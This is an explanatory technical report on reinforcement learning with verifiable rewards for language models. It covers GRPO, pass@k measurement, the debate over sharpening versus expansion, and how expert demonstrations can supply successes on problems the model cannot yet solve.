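# Combining expert demonstrations with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards: when imitation helps a language model go beyond its base model

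## How reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards works and why it stalls on hard problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. For a competition problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one or runs its code against a set of tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out the reasoning in advance. DeepSeek used the method in 2025 to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and many open projects followed.

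In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, a model that never solves a problem never earns a reward on it, so it learns nothing from that problem, however long training runs. A demonstration, meaning a worked solution by a human, a stronger model or the model itself, might give it something to learn from. Researchers agree on this but disagree about how to use demonstrations.

### Two ways to learn from a solution

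A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a problem $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to every possible next token, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, $\pi_\theta$ is called the policy.

The direct way to use a demonstration is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce it. The survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, gives the objective that, with its sign reversed, becomes this loss over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of problems and expert solutions:

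$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\sum_{t=1}^{\lvert y\rvert}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The loss on each token of the expert's solution is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, given all the preceding tokens. A token assigned a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one assigned 1% has a loss of 4.6. The loss is therefore largest where the expert does something the model would be unlikely to do, whether or not it matters for the answer.

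Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by checking its answers instead of having it imitate an expert's text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a verifier $\mathcal{V}$ takes a problem $x$ and the model's attempt $y$ and returns a reward $r = \mathcal{V}(x,y) \in \{0,1\}$, which is 1 only if the final answer is exactly right. Training maximises the average reward over the model's own complete attempts, called rollouts.

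Most of the work on this subject uses one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network of similar size to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts with one another. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem, scores them, and gives each an advantage:

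$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage tells how much better a rollout did than the group average, in units of the group's spread. Every token of the rollout receives the same advantage. (In *DeepSeekMath* a learned model supplied the rewards; the pairing with a plain right-or-wrong check came to prominence with DeepSeek-R1.) The full objective also contains a clipping rule, which limits how far one update can move the model, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Without those two the gradient is simple:

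$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\lvert y_i\rvert}\sum_{t} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})\right]$$

This is the SFT gradient with two changes. The text comes from the model instead of an expert, and each token has weight $A_i$ instead of 1. Much of the work on combining the two methods consists of choosing the text and the weights differently.

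### When every attempt fails

If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The update pushes the model strongly towards the successful solution and weakly away from each of the other seven.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so all eight advantages are 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Eight successes also contribute nothing, but then the model has little left to learn from that problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems on which practically no sampled group contains a success the "dead zone". Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's set of hard problems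 within 16 attempts.

A problem the model rarely solves provides almost as little training signal as one it never solves. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success with probability $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%. The problem would have to come up about 125 times on average to produce one useful group.

| Model's success rate on the problem | Chance of at least one success in 8 rollouts | In 64 rollouts |
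|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

Even when a group of rollouts on a hard problem happens to include a success, the resulting update is unreliable. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the part of the update that comes from successes is an average over $k$ successful rollouts, and its variance shrinks as $1/k$. When $k = 1$, that part depends on a single text. All tokens in the text share one advantage, so false starts get the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

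Failed groups also shrink the gradient from the rest of the batch. The loss is an average over all rollouts, so those with zero advantage add nothing to the sum but still count in the divisor. In the agent-training experiments of *Selective Rollout* (2026), about 40% of the rollouts in a batch had zero advantage. A rule for ending some attempts midway cut that share to about 28%. The share with nonzero advantage therefore rose from about 60% to 72%, which should increase the gradient by a factor of 1.2. The measured increase was 1.16.

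*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems with no correct rollout across training checkpoints and found a strong negative correlation with the model's performance ($r = -0.86$). This correlation cannot show how much those problems harm training, because a worse model would have more of them anyway.

More sampling is the natural remedy, but the table above suggests that it helps little on the hardest problems. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports an example with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Doubling the rollouts per question from four to eight, over a full pass through the data, raised GRPO's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 51.7 to 52.3. Another remedy, dynamic sampling, replaces groups with identical rewards with groups from other problems. This keeps the batch full of useful groups, but only by shifting training to problems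 the model can already solve sometimes.

*MAG* (2026), which trains agents to operate websites, had few such problems. It tried plain GRPO ten times, with different reward designs, task orderings and penalties, and no run produced a sustained gain. The agent never succeeded on most tasks, so dynamic sampling had nothing to resample. *MAG* concludes that the bottleneck was the model's capability, not the noise in its updates.

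### Whose text the model learns from

On-policy data, such as RLVR rollouts, is sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data, such as an expert's solution, comes from any other source. Wang and colleagues, among others, use a separate term, "offline", for data from a fixed set, but this report calls that data off-policy too.

The distinction matters because SFT trains the model only on situations that the expert reached. Once the model makes a mistake, it has to continue from a position that no demonstration covers, which makes another mistake more likely. *The Blindfolded Controller* (Khan, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) cites the classical result that the bound on the loss in performance from these errors grows with the square of the task's length. Mathematical solutions that run to thousands of tokens are long tasks in this sense.

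*DeepSeekMath* compares two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model in a small experiment on the same point. The first was trained on correct solutions that the starting model had generated before training, and the second on correct solutions sampled from the current model throughout training. They performed about equally at first, but the second later did clearly better on both benchmarks. Neither version was trained on expert text, so the experiment shows the value of fresh data but leaves open whether a good demonstration could make up for being stale.

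Using expert demonstrations in GRPO also poses a technical problem. GRPO corrects for small differences between the current model and the slightly older copy that generated a rollout by dividing the current model's token probabilities by the older copy's. For an expert's solution, the correction would require the expert's token probabilities, which are usually unknown because a human has none and a commercial model may not disclose them. Anyone who adds demonstrations therefore has to find a substitute for these probabilities.

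On-policy data has its own weakness, which is sameness. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69. If it puts 99% on one of them, the entropy is 0.06, and eight rollouts will almost always continue in the same way. RLVR tends to lower entropy as it goes on. On one set of competition problems Yue and colleagues measured 0.22 for a model after RLVR, against roughly 0.47 for its base model (the model before that training) at the same sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness the sampler allows. This feeds back into the difficulty with hard problems, since a model that writes eight near-copies of one wrong solution has in effect tried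 once.

### Measuring what a model can reach

To find out whether training has extended a model's reach, a single attempt per problem is too coarse. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. Running exactly $k$ attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew a larger number $n$ of samples, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

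$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ samples that contain only failures. Suppose that 2 of 256 samples are correct and $k$ is 32. The fraction is then $(224 \times 223)/(256 \times 255)$, about 0.77, and pass@32 is about 0.23. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate, $\hat p = 2/256$, and compute $1-(1-\hat p)^{32}$. That gives 0.22, and it errs on the low side on average, because the curve flattens as the success rate rises.

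A model that rarely solves a problem in one attempt is much more likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. One of the example problems in Chen and colleagues had a success rate of 0.005 per sample, which gives a pass@100 of 39%. Researchers therefore use pass@k at large $k$, often 128 to 1,024, as a proxy for what a model can solve at all, because it counts solutions that the model can produce but seldom does.

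The proxy is limited because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with enough samples it would solve any problem. "Cannot solve" therefore only has meaning for a given number of samples. No success in 256 samples is still compatible with a true success rate of about 1%, which is high enough for RLVR to find an occasional reward. Correct answers can also be guesses. Answers in some contests are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a program that guessed uniformly would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. To address this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems by hand, and also ran coding tasks, where a guess is unlikely to pass every test. Sampling temperature also affects the results. For one model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for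 pass@100, so comparing models at one fixed temperature can favour one of them.

Pass@k can distinguish sharpening from expansion. Sharpening raises the probability of solutions that the base model can already sample. If training lifts the success rate on a problem from 5% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 55 points while pass@256 stays near 100%. Expansion makes a problem solvable that the base model could not solve within the same sampling budget. For example, a rise in the success rate from one in 100,000 to 10% takes pass@256 from 0.3% to nearly 100%. The distinction depends on the budget. With a million samples, the base model would almost certainly solve the second problem too, so the same improvement would count as sharpening. Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions at large $k$, which would make RLVR almost pure sharpening, but other researchers have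 contested how far that holds.

Four benchmarks recur in the evidence:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong US high-school students with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers.
- HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is harder for current small models.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from an older and easier collection of competition mathematics.
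- LiveCodeBench gathers recent programming problems, dated so that testers can pick ones published after a model's training data, and checks solutions with unit tests.

The 4-billion-parameter model in *Self-Distillation Zero* scored 93.5% on MATH, 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 30.4% on HMMT 2025 after GRPO with four rollouts per question. A year's AIME has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a lead of two or three points on it is weak evidence of a real difference.

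### Demonstrations in games and robotics

Researchers used demonstrations to help reinforcement learning before they applied the idea to language models. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) trained a game-playing program first on recorded human play and then on a mixture of that play and its own. On 41 of 42 Atari games, it started with better scores than a strong program trained without demonstrations, and on 14 it ended above the best human demonstration. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) applied the same mixing to robots that insert one part into another.

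DAPG, introduced by Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), is the method closest in form to today's. A simulated robot hand first imitated 25 demonstrations per task, then trained with reinforcement learning, with an extra imitation term in the gradient. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) gives a formulation in which the weight of that term decays to zero during training, so the demonstrations have the most influence early on and the hand is trained only on reward by the end.

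In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack blocks, rewarding it only when every block was in place. With three blocks, the arm succeeded 1% of the time after imitation alone, never after reinforcement learning alone, and 1% of the time after imitation followed by reinforcement learning. It succeeded 99% of the time when they combined reinforcement learning with an imitation loss throughout training, switching the loss off wherever the arm had found a better action than the demonstrator's. With four blocks and the same reward, starting some practice runs from the middle of a demonstration raised the success rate from 1% to 54%.

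The failure of the two-stage recipe may not carry over to language models. Nair and colleagues traced it to the untrained value network, which ruined the imitated behaviour in the first round of updates, and GRPO has no value network. A pretrained language model also starts out far more capable than a robot arm that moves at random. Still, the block-stacking experiments already included small-scale versions of the options that researchers disagree about now.

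Some researchers mix demonstrations into the reinforcement learning, as *MAG* does by adding up to two expert attempts to a group, so that the model has a success to learn from even when all its own attempts fail. Others run SFT on demonstrations first and RLVR afterwards, as DeepSeek did at the start of DeepSeek-R1's training. Still others, as in *POPE* (2026), show the model only the opening of a solution as a hint and reward it for finishing, without training it to reproduce the expert's words.

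## Whether reinforcement learning alone can go beyond the base model

Expert demonstrations would matter much less if reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could, with enough training, teach a model to solve hard problems without them. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it can. Some hold that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find, and even makes it lose some of the rarer ones. Others report that RLVR has trained models to solve problems the base model could not. Both sides have good experiments, and much of the disagreement comes from the problems they chose for training and testing.

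### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, who compared open models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they started with pretrained models without supervised fine-tuning (SFT): Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. Both versions of each model got the same prompt and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

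With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than the base models. As the number of attempts $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for strong AIME results, began with a lead of nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 but fell behind as $k$ increased. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

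On 279 LiveCodeBench coding problems, the curves crossed as they had in mathematics. One of the trained models started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on 12,000 programming problems. The other was DeepCoder-14B, then the strongest open coding model trained with RLVR. For one block of about 50 problems, the paper lists which ones each 7-billion-parameter model solved. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

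Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read every correct answer to the grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could guess, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

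They also used perplexity to test whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, in the range of the base model's more typical texts. This is weaker evidence than the sampling results because it rests on two AIME problems, and an average over a long text can hide a few decisive steps. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains three tokens to which the base model assigns a probability of one in a thousand. Those three tokens make the solution a billion times less likely than if they were certain, but they raise its perplexity by only about 2%.

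By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate worked solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, stayed clearly above its base model across the whole curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can pass on ways of reasoning that RLVR does not produce.

In a controlled comparison, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with six RLVR algorithms on olympiad-level problems. Pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, but pass@256 hardly moved, from 69.1% for the base model to between 67.0% and 69.7% for the trained ones. On MATH-500, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at $k=256$, but the base model already solved 96.2% of the problems, leaving almost no room for improvement. With further training, pass@256 declined. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, it fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, while pass@1 rose from 25.1% to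 28.3%.

These findings come from particular training runs, most of them short by later standards, but newer models still show the pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 200 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that runs the base and trained models side by side. When the two models' top tokens differ, which happens about 4% of the time, the hybrid uses the trained model's top token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model.

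| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After GRPO | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts the base and trained models differ by less than one problem, so here the curves meet without clearly crossing. The hybrid keeps nearly all of the gain at one attempt, so RLVR seems to have changed only a small number of decisions. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough to recover 35% of the gain. At 256 attempts the hybrid solved 6.1 points more than the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0), but its lead over the base model could still be chance. The trained model had also become repetitive. Its 16 responses to a problem had 3.2 distinct openings on average, against 15.6 for the base model. RLVR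 may therefore teach choices that would help a model solve more problems if it did not also lose variety, though the experiment did not isolate the effect of that loss.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, the model can settle on a common but wrong approach and stop using the rare correct one. This doesn't happen on easy problems, where the usual approach is already right, or on problems the base model never solves, where it has no correct approach to lose.

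### Why coverage limits learning by sampling

The sharpening results fit a theoretical bound. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse algorithms that learn by drawing responses from a language model and asking for rewards. Their central quantity is the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

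Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, and $\pi^\star$ is the best model under a penalty of strength $\beta$ for differing from the base model. The coefficient is the largest factor by which training has to raise the probability of any response. If the best model writes a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is at least 500,000.

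The main lower bound concerns $T_{\text{comp}}$, the number of responses the algorithm has to draw:

$$T_{\text{comp}} \gtrsim \min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\ \exp\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gtrsim$ leaves out constant factors. The exponential term reflects the penalty: if the penalty is strong, even the best model stays close to the base. With a weak penalty the bound grows in step with the coverage coefficient, however clever the algorithm. It holds even for algorithms that may sample from updated models as well as from the base model.

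The number of reward checks need not depend on coverage if the algorithm deliberately seeks out novel responses. But the algorithm still has to find the responses worth checking, and that search takes computing time. In RLVR on mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no computation, the search accounts for most of the computing time.

Foster and colleagues prove this for a simplified class of models, roughly those in which training changes only the last layer. Their worst-case result shows that no algorithm can do better on some tasks, but it leaves open whether, on other tasks, practice on easier problems can raise the odds of solving harder ones.

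In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of coverage by varying it directly. The task was to produce an exact film quotation. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned some copies of each model to write the quotation more often and others to avoid it. They then trained every copy with a reward for the complete quotation. The table gives the probability of producing the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

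| Model | Quotation added beforehand | Unmodified | Quotation suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

Qwen3-8B failed because it never produced the quotation at the start, although the older and smaller Qwen2-7B succeeded. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and still made no progress for about 40 steps.

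Clay and colleagues nevertheless argue that RLVR can teach a model something new, and they attribute its apparent limits to the all-or-nothing reward. On a single AIME problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of attempts, training with this reward raised the rate only to 10.2%. When another language model gave partial credit for reaching any of five steps in the reference solution, the rate rose to 92.2%.

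That result is less of an exception than it seems. RLVR can readily learn from a success rate of 3.9%, since a group of eight rollouts would contain at least one success about 27% of the time. When Clay and colleagues first suppressed the correct answer to 0%, the model never reached it again even with partial credit, although its average reward climbed to about 0.6. The five steps also came from a worked solution, so an expert's knowledge entered the training through the reward instead of through text to imitate.

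### Problems just past the model's competence

The case that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model is clearest where researchers know exactly what the base model was trained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 examples from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

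On problems with 2–10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. This matches the sharpening that Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, training on 11–14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. In the paper's terms, this range is the edge of competence, where the base model usually fails but still finds a solution in some of its 128 attempts. Training far below or above this range did not produce the same gain.

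The improvement on problems with 15–20 operations matters most for the dispute, because the base model almost never solved them and the models trained on 11–14 operations were not trained on them. In the 11–14 range, RLVR could reinforce occasional successes. So what looks like sharpening on medium problems can produce expansion on harder ones that need a longer chain of the same operations.

Their test also guards against guessing more thoroughly than a manual check of a few dozen answers can. A program generates each problem from a graph of quantities and the links between them, then converts the model's solution into the same kind of graph and compares every value and link with the original. An attempt counts only if all the steps and the final answer are right, so correct answers with faulty reasoning cannot raise pass@128. Using the same check in the reward added another 4 to 5 points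 to pass@1 on the longest problems.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue think the two sides of this debate mostly measured different things. Yue and colleagues used ordinary mathematics and coding tasks, which pretraining covers heavily, whereas reports that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities tend to come from tasks that pretraining covers little. This explanation is plausible, but Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested it on tiny models and artificial problems. Nobody knows a commercial model's pretraining data as precisely as they knew theirs, so the only practical way to find the limit of such a model's ability is to sample answers and see which problems it solves occasionally.

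The model still needed some exposure to a context during pretraining. A further experiment varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of simple two-operation problems set in a second context, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning did not carry the model's skills over to that context. At 1% it did, even for problems with 20 operations.

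*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) replies directly to Yue and colleagues. The model must reduce a string of letters to a single target letter by applying replacement rules, using at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model needs shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" straight into "a".

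The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, but checking every step against the rules showed that the trained model relied increasingly on valid shortcuts.

They then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after SFT on demonstrations of single steps only. With 16 attempts, the GRPO model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. The starting model rarely solved any of these, even with 1,024 attempts. The GRPO model also used one kind of shortcut that neither the demonstrations nor the training problems had required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

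These problems are hard because of the length limit, so the experiment shows a model learning a shorter method for a task it can already do without the limit. The shorter method is still a new procedure, but learning it is very different from finding the key idea in an olympiad problem. In the letter task, 60% of the training problems also fitted within the limit, so the model had successes to learn from at the start.

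The same study explains why reinforcement learning can do more than imitating one's own successes. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce whichever of its own attempts succeeded, including any faulty steps they contain. In the letter task this improved results faster at first and then levelled off. GRPO also uses the failures. Take a group of $G$ rollouts with $n$ successes, and a step that appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all rollouts that contain the step gives

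$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

If two of eight rollouts succeed, a step that appears in one success and five failures gets a total advantage of about −1.15 under GRPO. GRPO therefore trains the model away from that step, while rejection fine-tuning would train the model to imitate it because it appears in a successful rollout.

### More steps and more rollouts

The 2025 runs may have been too short. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trains for thousands of steps on a mixture of mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the model exploring, it uses dynamic sampling and periodically resets the reference model used in the drift penalty. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that ProRL kept expanding what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and some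 unfamiliar ones, but reached a plateau on others.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, starts from that plateau. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped improving after 3,000 ProRL steps with 16 rollouts per problem, and more training of the same kind lowered its mathematics scores. With 512 rollouts per problem, the scores rose again.

Their explanation is also relevant to why RLVR loses rare solutions. An update raises the probability of sampled correct tokens and lowers that of sampled incorrect ones, which never reduces the total probability of correct tokens. But the update also shifts the probability of unsampled tokens. That shift can help or hurt, so the total can fall when there are few samples. The harmful part fades and the total is sure to grow only as the number of samples $N$ becomes large. On average, a token with probability $p$ contributes to the shift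 in proportion to $p^2(1-p)^N$. A token with a probability of 1% is missing from 16 samples 85% of the time, but from 512 samples only 0.6% of the time.

The analysis covers a single step with a single token, so it is at best a rough guide to solutions that run to thousands of tokens. More rollouts also help simply by raising the chance of at least one success. On a problem with a success rate of 0.1%, that chance rises from 1.6% with 16 rollouts to 40% with 512. But even 512 rollouts help very little on a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts. Yue and colleagues saw a small benefit when they went from 8 rollouts to 32, but their base model still outperformed the RL-trained model at large $k$.

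### Combining known skills

A model might have all the parts of a solution but be unable to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this case in 2025 with artificial functions. They first taught a model to compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ separately, without showing it $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute $f(g(x))$, and the ability to combine functions carried over to new settings.

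Other experiments found the opposite. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills, leaving out every problem that needed both. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill but mostly failed on problems that combined them. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

The choice of training problems may account for part of this conflict. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Every problem requires combining several operations, and the trained models could also handle more numbers and expressions of new forms. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on combined tasks improves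 the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied what happens when a model knows more than one method. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct one or both of two methods for solving arithmetic problems in an invented notation, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suits one of two problem types. The supervised examples had 2–5 steps, and reinforcement learning then used problems with 6–9 steps. Models taught only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and those taught only the backward method at about 50%. Models taught both exceeded 95% because they learned which method to use for each problem.

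No new method appeared in any of these runs. Reinforcement learning made a known method more reliable on longer problems, but only when the training problems were harder than the supervised examples. This agrees with the edge-of-competence result and suggests that demonstrations can help by adding a second method for reinforcement learning to select from.

### Complete solutions and their parts

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether RLVR creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do with the task. Qu proposes measuring two things before training. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it carries out each necessary step when told which step to take. Qu scores primitive coverage by the weakest step, since one step the model cannot do may block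 the whole solution.

If the base model's success rates on individual steps and on complete solutions are both high, RLVR mainly makes solutions it can already produce more likely, so pass@1 rises a lot and pass@k at large $k$ rises little, as Yue and colleagues found. If the model can do the steps but rarely combines them into a complete solution, RLVR can extend the range of problems it solves, provided that some of its attempts earn a reward. If the model can't do the steps either, it has to learn them first, for instance through SFT.

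Qu tested the scheme on three small models with two operations on strings of digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each problem required two to four operations in sequence, with both types used. Before reinforcement learning, the models received different supervised training. The table shows pass@1 on new problems before and after GRPO, which rewarded only attempts with every step correct.

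| Supervised training beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One operation, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both operations, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

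The models trained on both operations could do each almost perfectly, yet two of the three learned nothing from GRPO. Adding a hundred worked examples of combinations was enough for those two to learn from it. For Qwen3-1.7B with 100 combined examples, pass@64 rose from 18.0% to 48.2%, so the gains were not only sharpening.

Gemma went from solving none of the test problems to solving 47.6% without any combined examples, so it seems to be an exception to the rule. According to the training logs, however, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO began. Those few successes may have been enough to start the learning.

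The evidence for full-solution support is therefore much stronger than the evidence for primitive coverage. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that measuring individual steps improves the prediction. Some models trained on one operation and 300 combined examples failed almost every direct test of the other operation but used it correctly inside complete solutions. Nobody has yet tested the scheme on natural mathematics, where a solution can be divided into steps in many ways.

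Both sides can accept that learning from an all-or-nothing reward requires some rollouts to succeed. Yue and colleagues expect training to stay within the base model's habits because attempts outside them almost always fail. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that their models learned new procedures, but those models could already solve the easier training problems. The runs on 11–14 operations show that the successes need not come from the hardest problems. If the model solves neither a hard problem nor easier related ones, more training on the same reward will not help. A worked solution from outside the model is one way to provide the missing success.

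## The case for adding expert solutions to the model's own attempts

One way to supply the missing success is to add a worked solution to the model's own attempts and train on it as another attempt in reinforcement learning. LUFFY ("Learning to reason Under oFF-policY guidance") does this. Later work on mixed-policy training, where a single run learns from both rollouts and expert demonstrations, often uses LUFFY as a point of comparison.

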